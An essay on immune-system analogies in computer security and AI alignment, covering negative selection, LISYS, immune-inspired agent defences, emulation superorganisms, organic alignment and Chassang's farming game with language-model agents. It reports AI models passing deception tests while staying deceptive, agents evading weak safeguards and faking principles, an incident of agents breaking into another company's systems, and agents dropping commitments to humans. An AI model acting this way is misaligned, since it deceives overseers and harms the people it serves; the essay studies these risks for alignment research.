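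Traditional virus scanners search for code from known viruses, so they can miss new ones. T cells can recognise both known and new viruses. In *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994) based a program on the way the thymus screens T cells. Somayaji, in *Learning from the Immune System*, describes this work as the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer.

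### Negative selection

The method, called negative selection, protects data that should stay the same, such as a program file:

1. Cut the file into strings of equal length, for example 32 bits (ones and zeros). These normal strings play the part of the body's own proteins.
2. Generate a random string of the same length as a candidate detector.
3. Compare it with every normal string, and discard it if it matches any of them.
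4. Repeat until there are enough detectors.
5. From then on, compare the file with the detectors at regular intervals. No detector matched the original file, so any match means that something has changed.

Two strings match if they agree at a set number of positions in a row. Suppose the strings have four bits, a match takes two agreements in a row, and the normal strings are 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000. The candidate 1100 ends in two zeros, as 0000 does, so the program discards it. The candidate 1101 matches none of the four and becomes a detector. If a virus later changes 0000 to 0101, the new string has the same last three bits as the detector, so the program raises an alarm.

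### How many detectors and candidates are needed

Let *p* be the probability that two random strings match. Suppose the strings are 32 bits long and match if they agree on at least eight bits in a row. The first eight bits agree with probability 1/256. A run of eight can also begin at any of the next 24 positions, just after a bit where the strings differ, with probability 1/512 each. Adding these gives about 0.0508. This sum counts pairs with two separate runs twice, so the exact value is slightly lower, at 0.0502.

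A detector misses a random change with probability 1 − *p*, so *N* detectors all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, or roughly *e*⁻ᵖᴺ. If *f* is the miss rate we are willing to tolerate, the number of detectors needed is about

−ln(*f*)/*p*

For *f* = 0.1 this is 2.303/0.0502, or 46 detectors. A candidate survives comparison with *S* normal strings with probability (1 − *p*)ˢ, so the program has to generate about

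−ln(*f*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)ˢ)

candidates. With 40 normal strings, 13% of candidates survive, and the program needs about 360 of them. With 100, only 0.6% survive, and it needs about 7,900. The table compares this with a stricter rule that requires ten agreements in a row.

| Normal strings | Candidates, eight in a row (46 detectors) | Candidates, ten in a row (197 detectors) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 360 | 320 |
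| 100 | 7,900 | 640 |
| 128 | 34,000 | 890 |
| 200 | 1.4 million | 2,100 |

The number of detectors doesn't depend on the size of the file, so checking a string takes the same effort in a large file as in a small one. But under the looser rule, the number of candidates needed doubles with every 13 or 14 extra normal strings. A file of 655 strings would need about 20 quadrillion candidates. A stricter rule slows this growth, and the number of candidates is lowest when *p* is about 1/*S*. But each detector then covers fewer possible changes, so the program needs more detectors and must do more checking.

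Forrest and colleagues tested the formulas on random strings. With 128 normal strings, the program needed about 34,900 candidates to produce 46 detectors, close to the prediction, but the detectors missed 15.7% of changes instead of the predicted 9.4%. Detectors that must avoid many normal strings may resemble one another, which would leave more of the other possible strings uncovered.

Real files were easier to protect than random strings. In a program file of 655 strings, ten detectors caught a virus called Timid in every trial. A detector matched a string if the two agreed at nine positions in a row. Finding the ten detectors required generating about 7,300 candidates, whereas the formula predicts about 100 million. Real programs contain many repeated patterns, so their strings rule out fewer candidates than random strings would. The virus also altered many strings at once, which gave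 each detector several chances to catch it.

Each computer generates its own detectors, much as each person has different T cells. If three computers each miss a particular change 10% of the time, all three miss it one time in a thousand. This protects the group against something that spreads, but does little for the first computer it reaches.

### Kephart's virus defence at IBM

Jeffrey Kephart's team at IBM copied a different part of immunity, the body's ability to develop a specific response to a new infection and remember it. In *A Biologically Inspired Immune System for Computers*, Kephart pointed out that people were writing viruses ever faster and that growing networks would spread them faster. In his design, a computer that suspected an unknown virus ran decoy programs to capture a sample. It then chose a stretch of the virus's code that was very unlikely to occur in ordinary programs,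 and other machines used that stretch to find and remove the virus.

Choosing rare code serves the same purpose as self-tolerance, since a scanner that searched for common code would delete harmless programs. *An immune system for cyberspace* (Kephart, Sorkin and Swimmer, 1997) reported that the system could derive and distribute a remedy within minutes. The first part to reach customers, a neural network that distinguished infected programs from clean ones, had little to do with immunity. IBM was already selling it while the immune system was still a prototype, according to *Biologically Inspired Defenses Against Computer Viruses* (Kephart, 1995).

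### A network with detectors that live and die

Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest applied negative selection to network traffic, where what counts as normal keeps changing. *Architecture for an Artificial Immune System* describes their system, LISYS. Each string in LISYS records which two computers are communicating and for what service. A connection counts as normal if it occurs often.

A new detector spends four days on trial, and LISYS deletes it if it matches anything in that time. Survivors last two weeks on average, so the set of detectors keeps up with changes in the traffic. A detector normally raises an alarm only after about ten matches close together. A human operator then has a day to confirm the alarm, and if she does nothing, LISYS deletes the detector. Some confirmed detectors become long-lived memory detectors, which need only one match to raise an alarm.

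Hofmeyr and Forrest tested LISYS in simulations, using traffic they had recorded among 50 computers at the University of New Mexico. It detected all seven intrusions in the records, with 1.76 false alarms a day, or about one for every 14,000 connections. Most of this accuracy came from controls on the detectors. Shortening the trial period from four days to half a day raised false alarms to 15 a day. Requiring ten matches reduced false alarms almost tenfold, and the operator's check cut them to a third.

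Seven intrusions are too few to establish a detection rate. A system that catches two-thirds of such intrusions on average would catch all seven about 6% of the time. Hofmeyr and Forrest also left out traffic to web and file servers, which constantly receive connections from new computers and so have no stable pattern of normal connections.

In *Revisiting LISYS*, Balthrop, Forrest and Glickman tested a simplified version of LISYS on new data from a network of six computers. It clearly detected two of the five attacks in one group, and a scan in another group set off many alarms. This version had no operator, memory detectors or variation between computers, so it was not a fair test of the full system. Still, the earlier score of seven out of seven probably overstates how well LISYS would do elsewhere.

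Some abnormal strings resemble normal ones so closely that no detector can match them without also matching normal strings. D'haeseleer proved in *An Immunological Approach to Change Detection* that these gaps in detection exist for a large class of matching rules. In LISYS, each computer transforms the strings in its own way before comparing them, so the gaps differ from one computer to the next. Hofmeyr and Forrest took this idea from the variation in MHC molecules between people. In their simulations, it improved detection of strings similar to normal ones by up to a factor of three.

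LISYS had no equivalent of the thymus, because training all detectors in one place would have created a single point of failure. A human operator supplied the equivalent of the second signal that a T cell needs before it attacks. LISYS could find unusual connections, but the operator had to judge whether they were harmful.

### Criticism of negative selection

Jungwon Kim and Peter Bentley reported in 2001 that negative selection had "severe scaling problems". They described network traffic with strings of 33 symbols, each with ten possible values. When a match required four identical symbols in a row, their program produced no valid detectors in a day. When a match required nine, the program produced detectors easily, but they could not generate enough to cover the abnormal strings.

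This follows from the formulas, at least for random strings. With four agreements, *p* is about 0.0027, so if there were 10,000 normal strings, fewer than one candidate in 500 billion would survive. With nine agreements, *p* is about 0.00000002, and catching 90% of changes would take about 100 million detectors.

Balthrop and colleagues blamed the way Kim and Bentley had applied the algorithm, according to Somayaji's summary of their reply in *Immunology, Diversity, and Homeostasis* (2007). They also note that when the set of normal strings is fixed, faster methods can build detectors without random trial and error.

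In 2005 Thomas Stibor and colleagues raised a more basic objection, asking why a program should build detectors for everything abnormal when it could store normal examples and flag whatever differs from them. They compared a version of negative selection with a standard statistical method, the one-class support vector machine, which needed only normal examples. Negative selection also needed abnormal examples to become accurate. This was a serious problem because its main attraction was that it could supposedly learn from normal data alone.

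Michael Elberfeld and Johannes Textor later answered the objection about scaling by showing that a program can efficiently work out whether any valid detector would match a string, without generating the detectors. Their method removes the step that Forrest and colleagues had copied from the thymus, since the program no longer makes random candidates and destroys the unsuitable ones. The result doesn't show that negative selection is more accurate than its rivals.

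Negative selection is slow, but Somayaji explains that it lets each immune cell identify something foreign on its own, without a full list of what belongs in the body. A computer can store that list, so it doesn't have the same reason to use the slow method.

In 2003, Kim and Bentley, with Uwe Aickelin and others, used the danger model to propose that an unusual event should raise an alarm only if there were also signs of damage, such as abnormal memory use. Julie Greensmith, Aickelin and Steve Cayzer developed the idea into the dendritic cell algorithm, named after the immune cells that present protein fragments to T cells. They first tried it on a standard set of breast tumour records, which is a weak test of computer security. Stibor and others showed in 2009 that its central calculation amounts to a set of linear classifiers, which add up weighted signals and compare the total with a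 threshold. The algorithm takes the principle of requiring evidence of harm from immunology, but its "cells" are mostly a label, and the designer still has to decide which signals indicate danger.

### What survived in practice

Somayaji concluded in 2007 that the original virus detector had no clear advantage over cryptographic checksums. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file that almost certainly changes if the file changes. By then, research on negative selection had largely moved from security into machine learning.

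In 1997 Forrest, Somayaji and David Ackley proposed making copies of the same program differ internally, so that an attack on one would fail on others. Other researchers developed ways to randomise where a program keeps its data in memory, and by 2007 Windows Vista and many versions of Linux did this. Somayaji points out that the method is not biological, because diversity in nature comes from sex, death and the formation of new species. The analogy may have suggested the goal, but engineers had to find their own way to achieve it.

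The other idea was a graded response. Somayaji wrote a program called pH that slowed down any process behaving unusually instead of killing it. Hewlett-Packard later put a related method into some of its routers, limiting how fast a computer could make new connections. If such a system wrongly flags a harmless program, the program loses some time but can carry on. Somayaji modelled pH on homeostasis, the way a body keeps its internal conditions stable, and he considers the immune system closer to homeostasis than to pure defence.

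Somayaji also wrote that biological terms in a new security paper had become a sign of poor research. He thought the field was immature and might still succeed, but he pointed out that a body can lose hundreds of cells with little effect, whereas one wrong bit can crash a computer. A method that relies on expendable components may therefore fail in a system without them.

### Integrated Alignment

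Recent proposals apply immune principles to alignment, the effort to make an AI model behave as people intend. In *Towards Integrated Alignment*, Reis and La Cava (2025) distinguish behavioural methods, which examine a model's inputs and outputs, from representational methods, which examine the activity inside it. They want developers to combine the two, and list twelve design principles with parallels in immunology and cybersecurity.

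Many of these twelve principles are old. *Principles of a Computer Immune System* (Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 1997) already listed diversity, multiple layers, anomaly detection and not trusting any component. It also listed disposability, which has no counterpart among the twelve.

The most useful of the twelve is "strategic diversity", which means checking a model with different methods from those used to correct it. If developers train a model until a certain test no longer finds any deception, passing that test is weak evidence of honesty, because the model may have learned to pass it while remaining deceptive. Examining the model's internal activity might still reveal the problem. Killer T cells and natural killer cells complement each other in a similar way. The principle doesn't depend on immunology, though, and financial auditors already rely on it.

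Reis and La Cava use "negative selection" to mean turning down detectors that raise too many false alarms. This copies a real immune principle, although adjusting detectors already in use is closer to what regulatory T cells do than to selection in the thymus. Other parallels are only labels. For example, they compare shared databases of known faults to herd immunity, but herd immunity works because immune people rarely pass on an infection, and a database doesn't work that way.

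They report no experiment of their own but cite a study in which four teams looked for a hidden objective in a model, and one team found it by combining behavioural and representational methods. This shows that combining the methods can work, but not that it works better than either method alone.

Combining methods can also produce more false alarms, as Reis and La Cava acknowledge. If ten independent detectors each flag 1% of harmless behaviour, and any one can raise an alarm, together they will flag nearly 10%. Requiring several detectors to agree would reduce false alarms but miss more real problems.

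### The Agent-Native Immune System

Shen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Native Immune System*, propose defences that operate inside an AI agent while it works. They argue that training alone can't protect an agent if someone later tampers with its memory or tools. They explain their immune system by comparing the agent to a state, with training as its constitution and the immune system as its law enforcement.

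The design has six layers, each with a biological counterpart:

| Biological counterpart | Measure for the agent | How much is copied |
|---|---|---|
| DNA integrity and repair | Hardware that verifies the agent's identity | Mostly a label, since verification repairs nothing |
| Skin and other barriers | Isolation of risky operations | A shared principle, already common in computer security |
| Innate immunity | Fixed rules and known signs of attack | A shared principle, already common in virus scanners |
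| Adaptive immunity | New defences made in response to new attacks | A real immune principle |
| Regulation within tissues | Checks on messages between agents | A loose resemblance |
| Immune memory and vaccines | Sharing of successful defences | Partly copied, though bodies do not share memory cells |

The closest copy of an immune mechanism is a "thymus simulator", which tests each proposed defence on a collection of harmless agent actions and rejects those that block too many. Shen and colleagues call the share of harmless actions blocked the autoimmunity rate. Negative selection also discards candidates that react to normal behaviour before they are used, but it generates them at random, whereas this system designs them in response to observed weaknesses.

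Shen and colleagues also adapt equations from epidemiology to model how harmful behaviour might spread among agents and how "vaccines" might stop it. The equations need more work, because agents that lose their protection disappear from the model instead of becoming vulnerable again, and new protected agents appear without coming from any other group.

Shen and colleagues describe their work as a conceptual framework and say they have not yet run large-scale experiments on false positives, response times or how long the defences last. They suggest a limit of 1–5% on the autoimmunity rate, which could still disrupt many harmless tasks. If a harmless task takes 50 actions, each with an independent 1% chance of being blocked, the system would interrupt about 39% of such tasks at least once. At 5%, it would interrupt 92%.

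## AI agents as cells of a larger whole

Immune-inspired software protects one computer or one agent, but how a large population of agents would behave is a separate question. Several writers have compared such a population to a body and each agent to a cell. The comparison fits AI agents better than human citizens in one respect, because anyone with access to a program can copy it exactly. A thousand agents running on one model may therefore start out as alike as the cells of an embryo.

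### Copied minds that accept deletion

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considers emulations, programs that would imitate human brains closely enough to do almost any mental work. Nobody has made one yet. Shulman argues that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He calls these groups superorganisms.

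Much of his argument is economic. Suppose a worker gets twice as much done in her best hour as in an average one, and she works sixteen hours a day and sleeps eight. Her employer could save the state of her emulation at its best moment, start a new copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy an hour later. Running around the clock, these copies would do three times as much work as an emulation that kept her normal day. Shulman expects a severalfold gain on tasks that take less than about an hour. For longer jobs, the employer would save a new state once a copy had learned what the job required.

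Deletion would also make it easier to experiment on emulations. An organisation could teach a million copies in different ways, use the best learners as the template for the next round and delete the rest. It could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs or brain surgery. Shulman expects most such changes to leave an emulation impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make it more productive. Emulations that cared about their own survival would try to escape such treatment, so the gains would go to groups whose members accept it.

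Copies of a loyal emulation start out loyal, but different experiences may change their values. Shulman proposes testing the saved state thoroughly, letting each copy work only briefly, and then replacing it with a fresh copy of the same state. This resembles the division between an animal's germ line and its soma, with the saved state as the germ line and the working copies as the soma. An animal lineage clears out most of its mutant cells once a generation, when it passes through a single cell. A superorganism of emulations could replace its working copies every few hours, which would leave a deviant copy almost no time to found a lineage.

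Unlike a liver cell, an emulation would have an opinion about its own death. Shulman thinks some people already hold views that would let them accept deletion. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, and someone who agrees might regard replacement by a copy saved the night before as no worse than forgetting an evening. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought she dies. Other people might accept deletion for a cause, as some soldiers accept death.

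Being identical is not enough to make copies cooperate. Two copies of someone determined to live would compete for the same computer. Hamilton's rule explains why selection favours sacrifice among cloned cells, but emulations would cooperate only if they had the right values.

Shulman expects the market to select for those values. Because copying is cheap, wages would fall until they just covered the price of hardware. A lineage with even a modest advantage could outbid the others for that hardware. A government could forbid the practice, but an economy of emulations might double every few weeks, so a country that allowed it could soon overpower one that didn't.

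War would widen the gap. A country might be able to destroy its enemy by striking first, but only by losing 90% of its own population to retaliation. This would be a disaster for people who care about their own lives, but for a superorganism it would be a larger version of the deletion that happens every day, and it could replace the dead as it built new computers with captured resources. The tenfold growth needed to recover would take about ten weeks if its population doubled every three weeks.

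The same discipline might also help keep the peace between states that distrust each other. Two such states could set up inspection teams of AI copies from both sides, running inside software that both could examine. The inspectors would send only short, public messages, to prevent them from using codes, and each could raise an alarm independently. Regular resets would erase any secrets they had learned, so a state could admit them without helping a future attacker.

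Superorganisms might extend such agreements to form a singleton, a single authority that governs the whole world. Shulman thinks this would reduce the danger from unrestrained competition, which might push emulations into risky changes to their own minds, but increase the danger of a world authority with terrible values. A state with one police copy for every resident could enforce either a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

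### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson, who has also written about emulations, replied in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He observes that in nature and human organisations, close agreement on values is found mostly at small scales. Values agree more within one brain than within a family, and more within a firm than within a nation. If shared values were easy to maintain and brought huge gains, we might expect them to be more common in large groups.

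Hanson suspects that Shulman thinks of values as a small file that a large mind can easily store in each of its parts. Values may instead be tied to everything else a mind learns. As the parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, their values may change too, and finding and correcting those changes could take a lot of resources.

Resets avoid this drift but throw away what the copies have learned. Suppose one copy becomes an excellent surgeon and another an excellent lawyer. There may be no way to merge them, and a single mind that is fairly good at both jobs may be much worse at each than the specialist. The organisation could keep two saved states, but then it no longer has one mind with one set of values. Bodies largely avoid this problem because a liver cell and a nerve cell carry the same genes and switch on different ones, so specialising doesn't alter what they share. A mind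 may store its skills and values in the same connections, so learning a job could also change its values.

Hanson also argues that evolution has long shaped people to fit into loyal teams, so making minds still more loyal would probably sacrifice something else, such as mental agility. This argument is less convincing, because evolution also rewarded people who got ahead of their own teammates. People may therefore be much less loyal than they could be without losing ability.

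Most practically, he argues that property, contracts and trade could supply most of the same gains. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land yielded too little, and efficient farmers displaced others without anyone being devoted to a collective. Before an emulation was copied, it could agree that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Emulations would need property law anyway to stop other lineages from robbing or enslaving them, and applying it among copies of one mind would add little expense.

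A contract of this kind needs an enforcer, though, because a copy that is about to end has a strong reason to break it. Hanson's alternative is therefore stronger in an economy with working courts than in a war or between states that recognise no common court. Hanson accepts that many copies of one highly trained worker would coordinate somewhat better than strangers, but he sees no reason for this advantage to extend to a whole civilisation.

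AI agents already work partly as Shulman described, since many copies of one model can start each task from the same state. But agents may also keep notes and exchange messages, which can carry changes from one task to the next.

### Organic alignment

Shulman's superorganism depends on exact copies and frequent deletion. Emmett Shear, who founded the streaming site Twitch and was briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI, hopes that agents that differ from one another can learn to cooperate as cells do. He and David Bloomin founded the company Softmax to study this. *Align to flourish*, the mission statement Softmax published in April 2025, defines organic alignment as what happens when individuals that depend on one another take on a shared goal, the flourishing of the whole group. On this account, liver cells and muscle cells do different work but share the goal of keeping the organism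 healthy.

Softmax contrasts this with hierarchical alignment, in which an AI obeys a person or a set of rules. A hierarchy fails when the person or the rules are wrong, which is likely to happen more often as the AI becomes more intelligent. Control would therefore work best on the weak systems that need it least. Organically aligned agents keep adjusting to one another, so greater intelligence should make them better at staying aligned. According to Softmax's *Who we are*, the same kinds of agents stay aligned with people and with each other.

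The biology supports this less than it seems to. Softmax describes cells as learning to come together, but an animal's cells descend from a single cell and start out genetically identical. Agents that meet in a training program are more like the unrelated partners in Queller's egalitarian unions. These partners need each other, and it is unclear what people would contribute once machines could do all the work.

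Softmax also points out that evolution has aligned living things in this way more often than in any other. This is weak evidence that engineers should do the same, because evolution cannot plan a design from the top down. The rarity of top-down designs in nature therefore doesn't show that they work badly.

Shear has said, as a deliberate stereotype, that failures of organic alignment look like cancer and failures of hierarchical alignment look like coups. Under organic alignment, each agent has to keep itself aligned constantly, and any of them may go wrong. He also accepts that an immune system has to step in when cells fail to keep themselves aligned. This fits the evidence from bodies, but it means that Softmax can't rely on shared goals alone. A population of organically aligned agents would still need police, with the usual problems of false positives and police abuse.

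Critics reply that this defence may be too slow. A tumour usually takes years to grow from one cell, which gives the body many chances to stop it, but a program might copy itself across thousands of computers in minutes. If attacking is much easier than defending, a disaster could still happen in a population where nearly every agent is well behaved.

Cooperation among AIs might also leave people out. If AIs did all the productive work and people only consumed the results, a healthy community of AIs might come to treat people as parasites. Softmax says human societies also align themselves organically, and some of those societies have produced dictators.

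Softmax has tried to study cooperation in simulated worlds. A researcher it has funded writes in *alignment first intelligence later* that small virtual agents in its early experiments tended to settle into stable roles. Softmax's *The Alignment League Benchmark* describes a set of games the company created next. The benchmark assigns agents to teams at random and identifies the agents whose teams do better. In the first game, *Cogs vs Clips*, agents gather resources and defend a colony against a hostile swarm. They can communicate only by moving and displaying symbols, so they have to work out what their teammates intend.

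This is a useful measure of how good a teammate an agent is, but it doesn't cover how the agent treats anyone outside the team. A skilled member of a gang of thieves might score very well. Softmax plans to include human players in the long run.

The company has since replaced its original software, *cogames*, with Coworld, a broader platform on which people can publish games and enter their own agents. Softmax's *Division standings* lists *Cogs vs Clips* beside a version of the board game Catan and a political game in which agents elect a consul who taxes everyone. The Catan and consul games both reward an individual winner, so they test negotiation more than devotion to a group.

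As of October 2026, Softmax calls itself an independent research lab and still gives organic alignment as its mission. Its *Essays and research* includes new essays by Bloomin and Shear on the origins of trust and on the main approaches to alignment. An April essay, *Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026), compares how language models answer a poll that had divided people online over whether to cooperate. Games and polls can show when agents cooperate with one another. Testing Softmax's larger claim, that such agents will also stay aligned with people, requires a situation in which people have little to offer the agents in return.

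### Growth without limit

Shear also regards endless growth as a form of cancer. In his view, an AI that tries to become a singleton is already cancerous, whatever it plans to do with its power.

Growth makes a cell cancerous only if it harms the rest of the body. Embryos and *NOTCH1* clones, for example, grow without being cancerous. An AI that seized computers and electricity from everyone else would resemble a tumour, while one that grew because people kept choosing to use it might not.

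The comparison also understates the danger that an AI could outlive a society it ruined. Nearly all tumours die with their hosts, but an AI might survive if it could run its own power stations and factories.

Some people who compare superintelligence to cancer draw hope from the history of life. Cells joined together into bodies that did things no single cell could do, such as travelling to the Moon. No giant cell ever took over the Earth by eating all the others. These people argue that humanity should likewise improve its cooperation rather than build a single overwhelming mind.

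That may be good advice, but this history is a poor reason to expect success. Bodies became good at suppressing cancer because countless animals with weaker defences died, while others survived and bred. Humanity has only one global civilisation, so natural selection cannot favour well-defended civilisations over others.

### Chassang's farming game

Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, asks whether agents that police one another can keep serving people who give them nothing in return. Sylvain Chassang, an economist at Princeton, imagines a future in which AI agents do all the productive work and people can set only their initial principles. He represents this as a game in which half of the agents grow barley and half grow hops. Each round has three stages:

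1. **Planting.** Each farm chooses between two kinds of seed.
2. **Trading.** Each barley farm meets a random hops farm. Both have to agree to trade, because beer requires both crops.
3. **Expansion.** Each farm divides its beer between humans and its own growth. Some farms then close, and new ones open in their place. The more beer a farm invests, the more of the new farms it is likely to win, and these inherit its principles.

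Sending beer to humans slows a farm's growth. Suppose 99 farms send half of their beer to humans and one selfish farm sends none, so it invests twice as much as each of the others. If 40 of the 100 farms close each round, the selfish farm will have about 1.4 successors on average, counting itself if it survives, while each of the others will have slightly fewer than one. Selfishness will therefore tend to spread.

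Farms can resist selfish partners by refusing to trade with them, since a farm without a partner makes no beer. But this rule needs protection too. In a population where every farm shares its beer and refuses partners that don't, a mutant farm that shares but trades with anyone loses nothing, because nobody checks whether it refuses selfish partners. Such farms can become common by chance, and selfish farms can then trade with them and grow.

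The population could add a rule against trading with farms that accept selfish partners, but then nobody would enforce the new rule. However many such rules are added, a farm can ignore the last one without penalty, which leaves the rule before it unenforced. The same problem, called second-order defection, arises when people punish cheats. Chassang proves that no finite number of these rules makes sharing stable in his model.

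### Why recursive enforcement resists mutants and still fails

A rule that also protects itself leaves no unprotected top level. Farms that follow such a rule, which Chassang calls norm enforcers, refuse to trade with any partner that does not share all their principles, including the principle of refusing such partners. A mutant that drops any principle can then trade only with other mutants.

Let *s* be the share of beer that norm enforcers send to humans, and *m* the fraction of farms that are mutants. A norm enforcer meets another with probability 1 − *m* and then invests 1 − *s* of its beer. A mutant meets another mutant with probability *m* and invests at most all of its beer. The norm enforcers grow faster as long as

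(1 − *s*)(1 − *m*) > *m*, or *m* < (1 − *s*)/(2 − *s*)

If they send half of their beer to humans, they can drive out mutants that make up less than a third of the population.

This protection is lopsided because selfish farms gain the advantage once they exceed a third of the population, while norm enforcers need more than two-thirds to regain it. If mutations keep occurring in both directions, the population will eventually cross each threshold by chance, but it will cross the lower one far more often.

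Chassang calculates how often each type takes over a population in which one farm closes at a time and mutations are very rare. With *N* farms, a single selfish mutant takes over a population of norm enforcers with probability 1/(2 − *s*)ᴺ⁻¹. A single norm enforcer takes over a selfish population with probability ((1 − *s*)/(2 − *s*))ᴺ⁻¹. For ten farms that send half of their beer to humans, these probabilities are about one in 38 and one in 19,683. In the long run, the population would consist of norm enforcers only about 0.2% of the time.

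That long run can last an extremely long time. With 100 farms, a lone selfish mutant would succeed about once in 3 × 10¹⁷ attempts, so rare mutations cannot explain a collapse within 100 rounds. A faster collapse requires frequent mutations that produce many deviant farms at once.

Chassang's proposed solution is pragmatic norm enforcers, which share with humans and refuse deviant partners only while they are a large majority. When they are few, they keep their beer and trade with everyone, as selfish farms do, so they are never at a disadvantage. If the full share for humans is half, the enforcers can safely start sharing once they make up at least two-thirds of the population.

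Under these conditions, when mutations are very rare, a population with only pragmatic and selfish farms is entirely pragmatic at least half of the time. This is a large improvement on 0.2%, but humans may still receive nothing for long periods. They could survive this only if they had another source of food or had stored enough.

### Results with language models

Chassang also ran the game with a language model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, making every decision. He did ten runs for each starting constitution. Each run had 100 farms and lasted 100 rounds, with 40 farms closing per round. A constitution was a list of up to ten short principles in plain English, and a farm could read its partner's constitution before trading. Under every constitution, at least half of the beer was supposed to go to humans, although the pragmatic one lowered this to 30% if the trading partner had made no commitment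 to share.

The simple altruists accepted every partner. Altruistic enforcers refused partners that did not promise humans at least 40%. Norm enforcers also refused partners that were not selective themselves. Pragmatic norm enforcers applied both restrictions only if humans had received more than 40% of the beer in the previous round. Otherwise, they required only that a partner send humans something.

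After each round, the model revised every farm's constitution based on that farm's recent results. Before each revision, every constitution had a 25% chance of getting a new principle, which the model wrote from scratch in one of its ten slots, chosen at random by the program. The constitution was also the farm's only memory, so notes about good seeds competed for space with promises to humans.

| | Altruists | Altruistic enforcers | Norm enforcers | Pragmatic norm enforcers |
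|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of beer sent to humans | 13.9% | 21.6% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| Beer sent to humans | 2,371 | 3,412 | 3,472 | 4,334 |
| All beer produced | 17,016 | 15,787 | 13,034 | 13,162 |
| Successful trades | 99.1% | 91.8% | 76.3% | 76.5% |

Policing raised the share of beer that humans received but destroyed some of the beer. Norm enforcers lost nearly a quarter of their trades and produced 23% less beer than altruists. They gave humans a larger share than altruistic enforcers did but almost the same amount, and the small difference in amount could easily be due to chance. Pragmatic farms sent about 27% more beer than altruistic enforcers, but the statistical evidence is only moderate (*p* ≈ 0.05).

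Sharing declined under all four constitutions. In the last 20 rounds, humans received only about 6% of the beer in the first three groups. The pragmatic farms shared the most throughout. If the altruists had kept their original promise, they would have sent more than 8,500 units, roughly twice what the pragmatic farms sent.

The promises mostly weakened gradually. Many late constitutions still mentioned humans, but with weaker commitments or more conditions. Farms also kept refusing many trades after they had stopped sending much beer to humans. By then this policing was mostly waste, because the norm it was meant to protect was gone.

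Some of the decline may come from rewriting rather than competition. A 25% chance of rewriting one slot in ten gives each principle a 2.5% chance of being overwritten per round. Unless restored, a principle would have only an 8% chance of surviving all 100 rounds, even if generosity had no effect on growth. A run that allocated new farms at random would show how much of the decline selection caused.

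The constitutions also differ in how many principles mention humans. The altruists' list has one, each of the unconditional enforcers' lists has two, and the pragmatic list has three. A repeated commitment is harder to erase by overwriting one slot, so repetition may explain part of the pragmatic farms' advantage.

Runs with other models support the general pattern. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, humans received 16.9%, 25.2%, 27.1% and 34.4% of the beer under the same four constitutions, in the same order. Chassang also made two sets of single runs with gpt-5-mini. The pragmatic farms did best in both, but in one set norm enforcers sent humans less beer than altruistic enforcers did.

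The model leaves out deception, which could matter more than the points above. A farm in the model always sees its partner's real constitution, whereas tumours escape the immune system partly by hiding what would identify them. A real agent might display good principles and ignore them. Chassang acknowledges the problem and suggests that agents could judge one another by their past choices instead. He also notes that mutual policing needs many separate producers, since an agent that makes everything itself has no trading partner to lose.

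### Lessons from bacteria

Chassang draws practical advice from other evolving populations. Low doses of antibiotics can favour resistant bacteria without killing the rest, and he argues that agents may similarly learn to get around weak safeguards. Bacteria also pass resistance to one another on small rings of DNA called plasmids, much as agents could pass on a technique in a file or message. Health authorities hold some antibiotics in reserve, and he suggests keeping some advanced AI models out of general use so that other agents can't adapt to them.

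He sees similar dynamics in the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents spread ideas and methods to one another through a shared message board, though they did not make full copies of themselves, as farms do in his game.

Avoiding weak treatment helps to stop resistance from spreading in the first place, while adaptive therapy for cancer is for tumours that probably contain resistant cells already, so the two approaches conflict less than they seem to. To choose between them for AI agents, we would need to know whether agents that can evade the safeguards already exist, and whether their operators could find and stop them all.

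### Policing for the benefit of outsiders

Chassang's farms differ most from the cells of a body in who benefits from the policing. A killer T cell that destroys a tumour cell helps the animal pass on the T cell's own genes. In Frank's model, too, the members of a group share the gain from policing. Chassang's farms, by contrast, gain nothing from the beer they send to humans.

Selection between groups therefore works against the norm. A population of farms that sends away half its beer grows more slowly than an equally peaceful population that keeps it all. Chassang points out that this makes his problem harder than explaining how punishment evolved among people, where groups that punish cheats can gain from the resulting cooperation.

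People would have to ensure that agents benefited from serving them. Dairy cows give far more milk than their calves need because farmers choose which cows breed. Chassang's model excludes this kind of control by assumption, but people who still decided which agents received computing power could favour those that served them well. They would also favour any agents that had only become good at appearing to serve them well.

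## When the components are persons

When a farm closes in Chassang's game, nobody loses anything, because the farms exist only as entries in a program. But suppressing a rebel affects a real person, so a defender of premise 4 has to show that suppression is permissible as well as wise, and measurements of tumours can't establish that it is permissible.

### The separateness of persons

Someone who goes to the dentist accepts pain now to avoid worse pain later, which is sensible because the same person feels the pain and gets the benefit. Utilitarians, who hold that we should produce the greatest total well-being, reason similarly about groups, and may accept harm to one person to spare others a greater harm. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* quotes the best-known complaint against utilitarianism, from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls wrote that it "does not take seriously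 the distinction between persons", because it extends to a whole society the kind of choice a person makes about their own life.

*Ethics, Personal Identity, and Ideals of the Person* quotes Rawls's claim that "the correct regulative principle for anything depends on the nature of that thing". A society consists of distinct people with their own aims, so a principle that suits a single organism may not suit a society.

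The philosopher Robert Nozick went further in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), denying that there is a social entity that makes sacrifices for its own good. He argued that there are only individual people, and that harming one of them to help the rest is using that person for the others' benefit, because the person harmed gets nothing in return and has only one life.

A liver cell is alive, but it has no experiences or plans, so it loses nothing it could care about when it dies. Spencer's argument from feeling rules out sacrificing citizens to the state, but it doesn't settle whether a government may sacrifice one citizen to make nine others happier. Rawls and Nozick address that case too.

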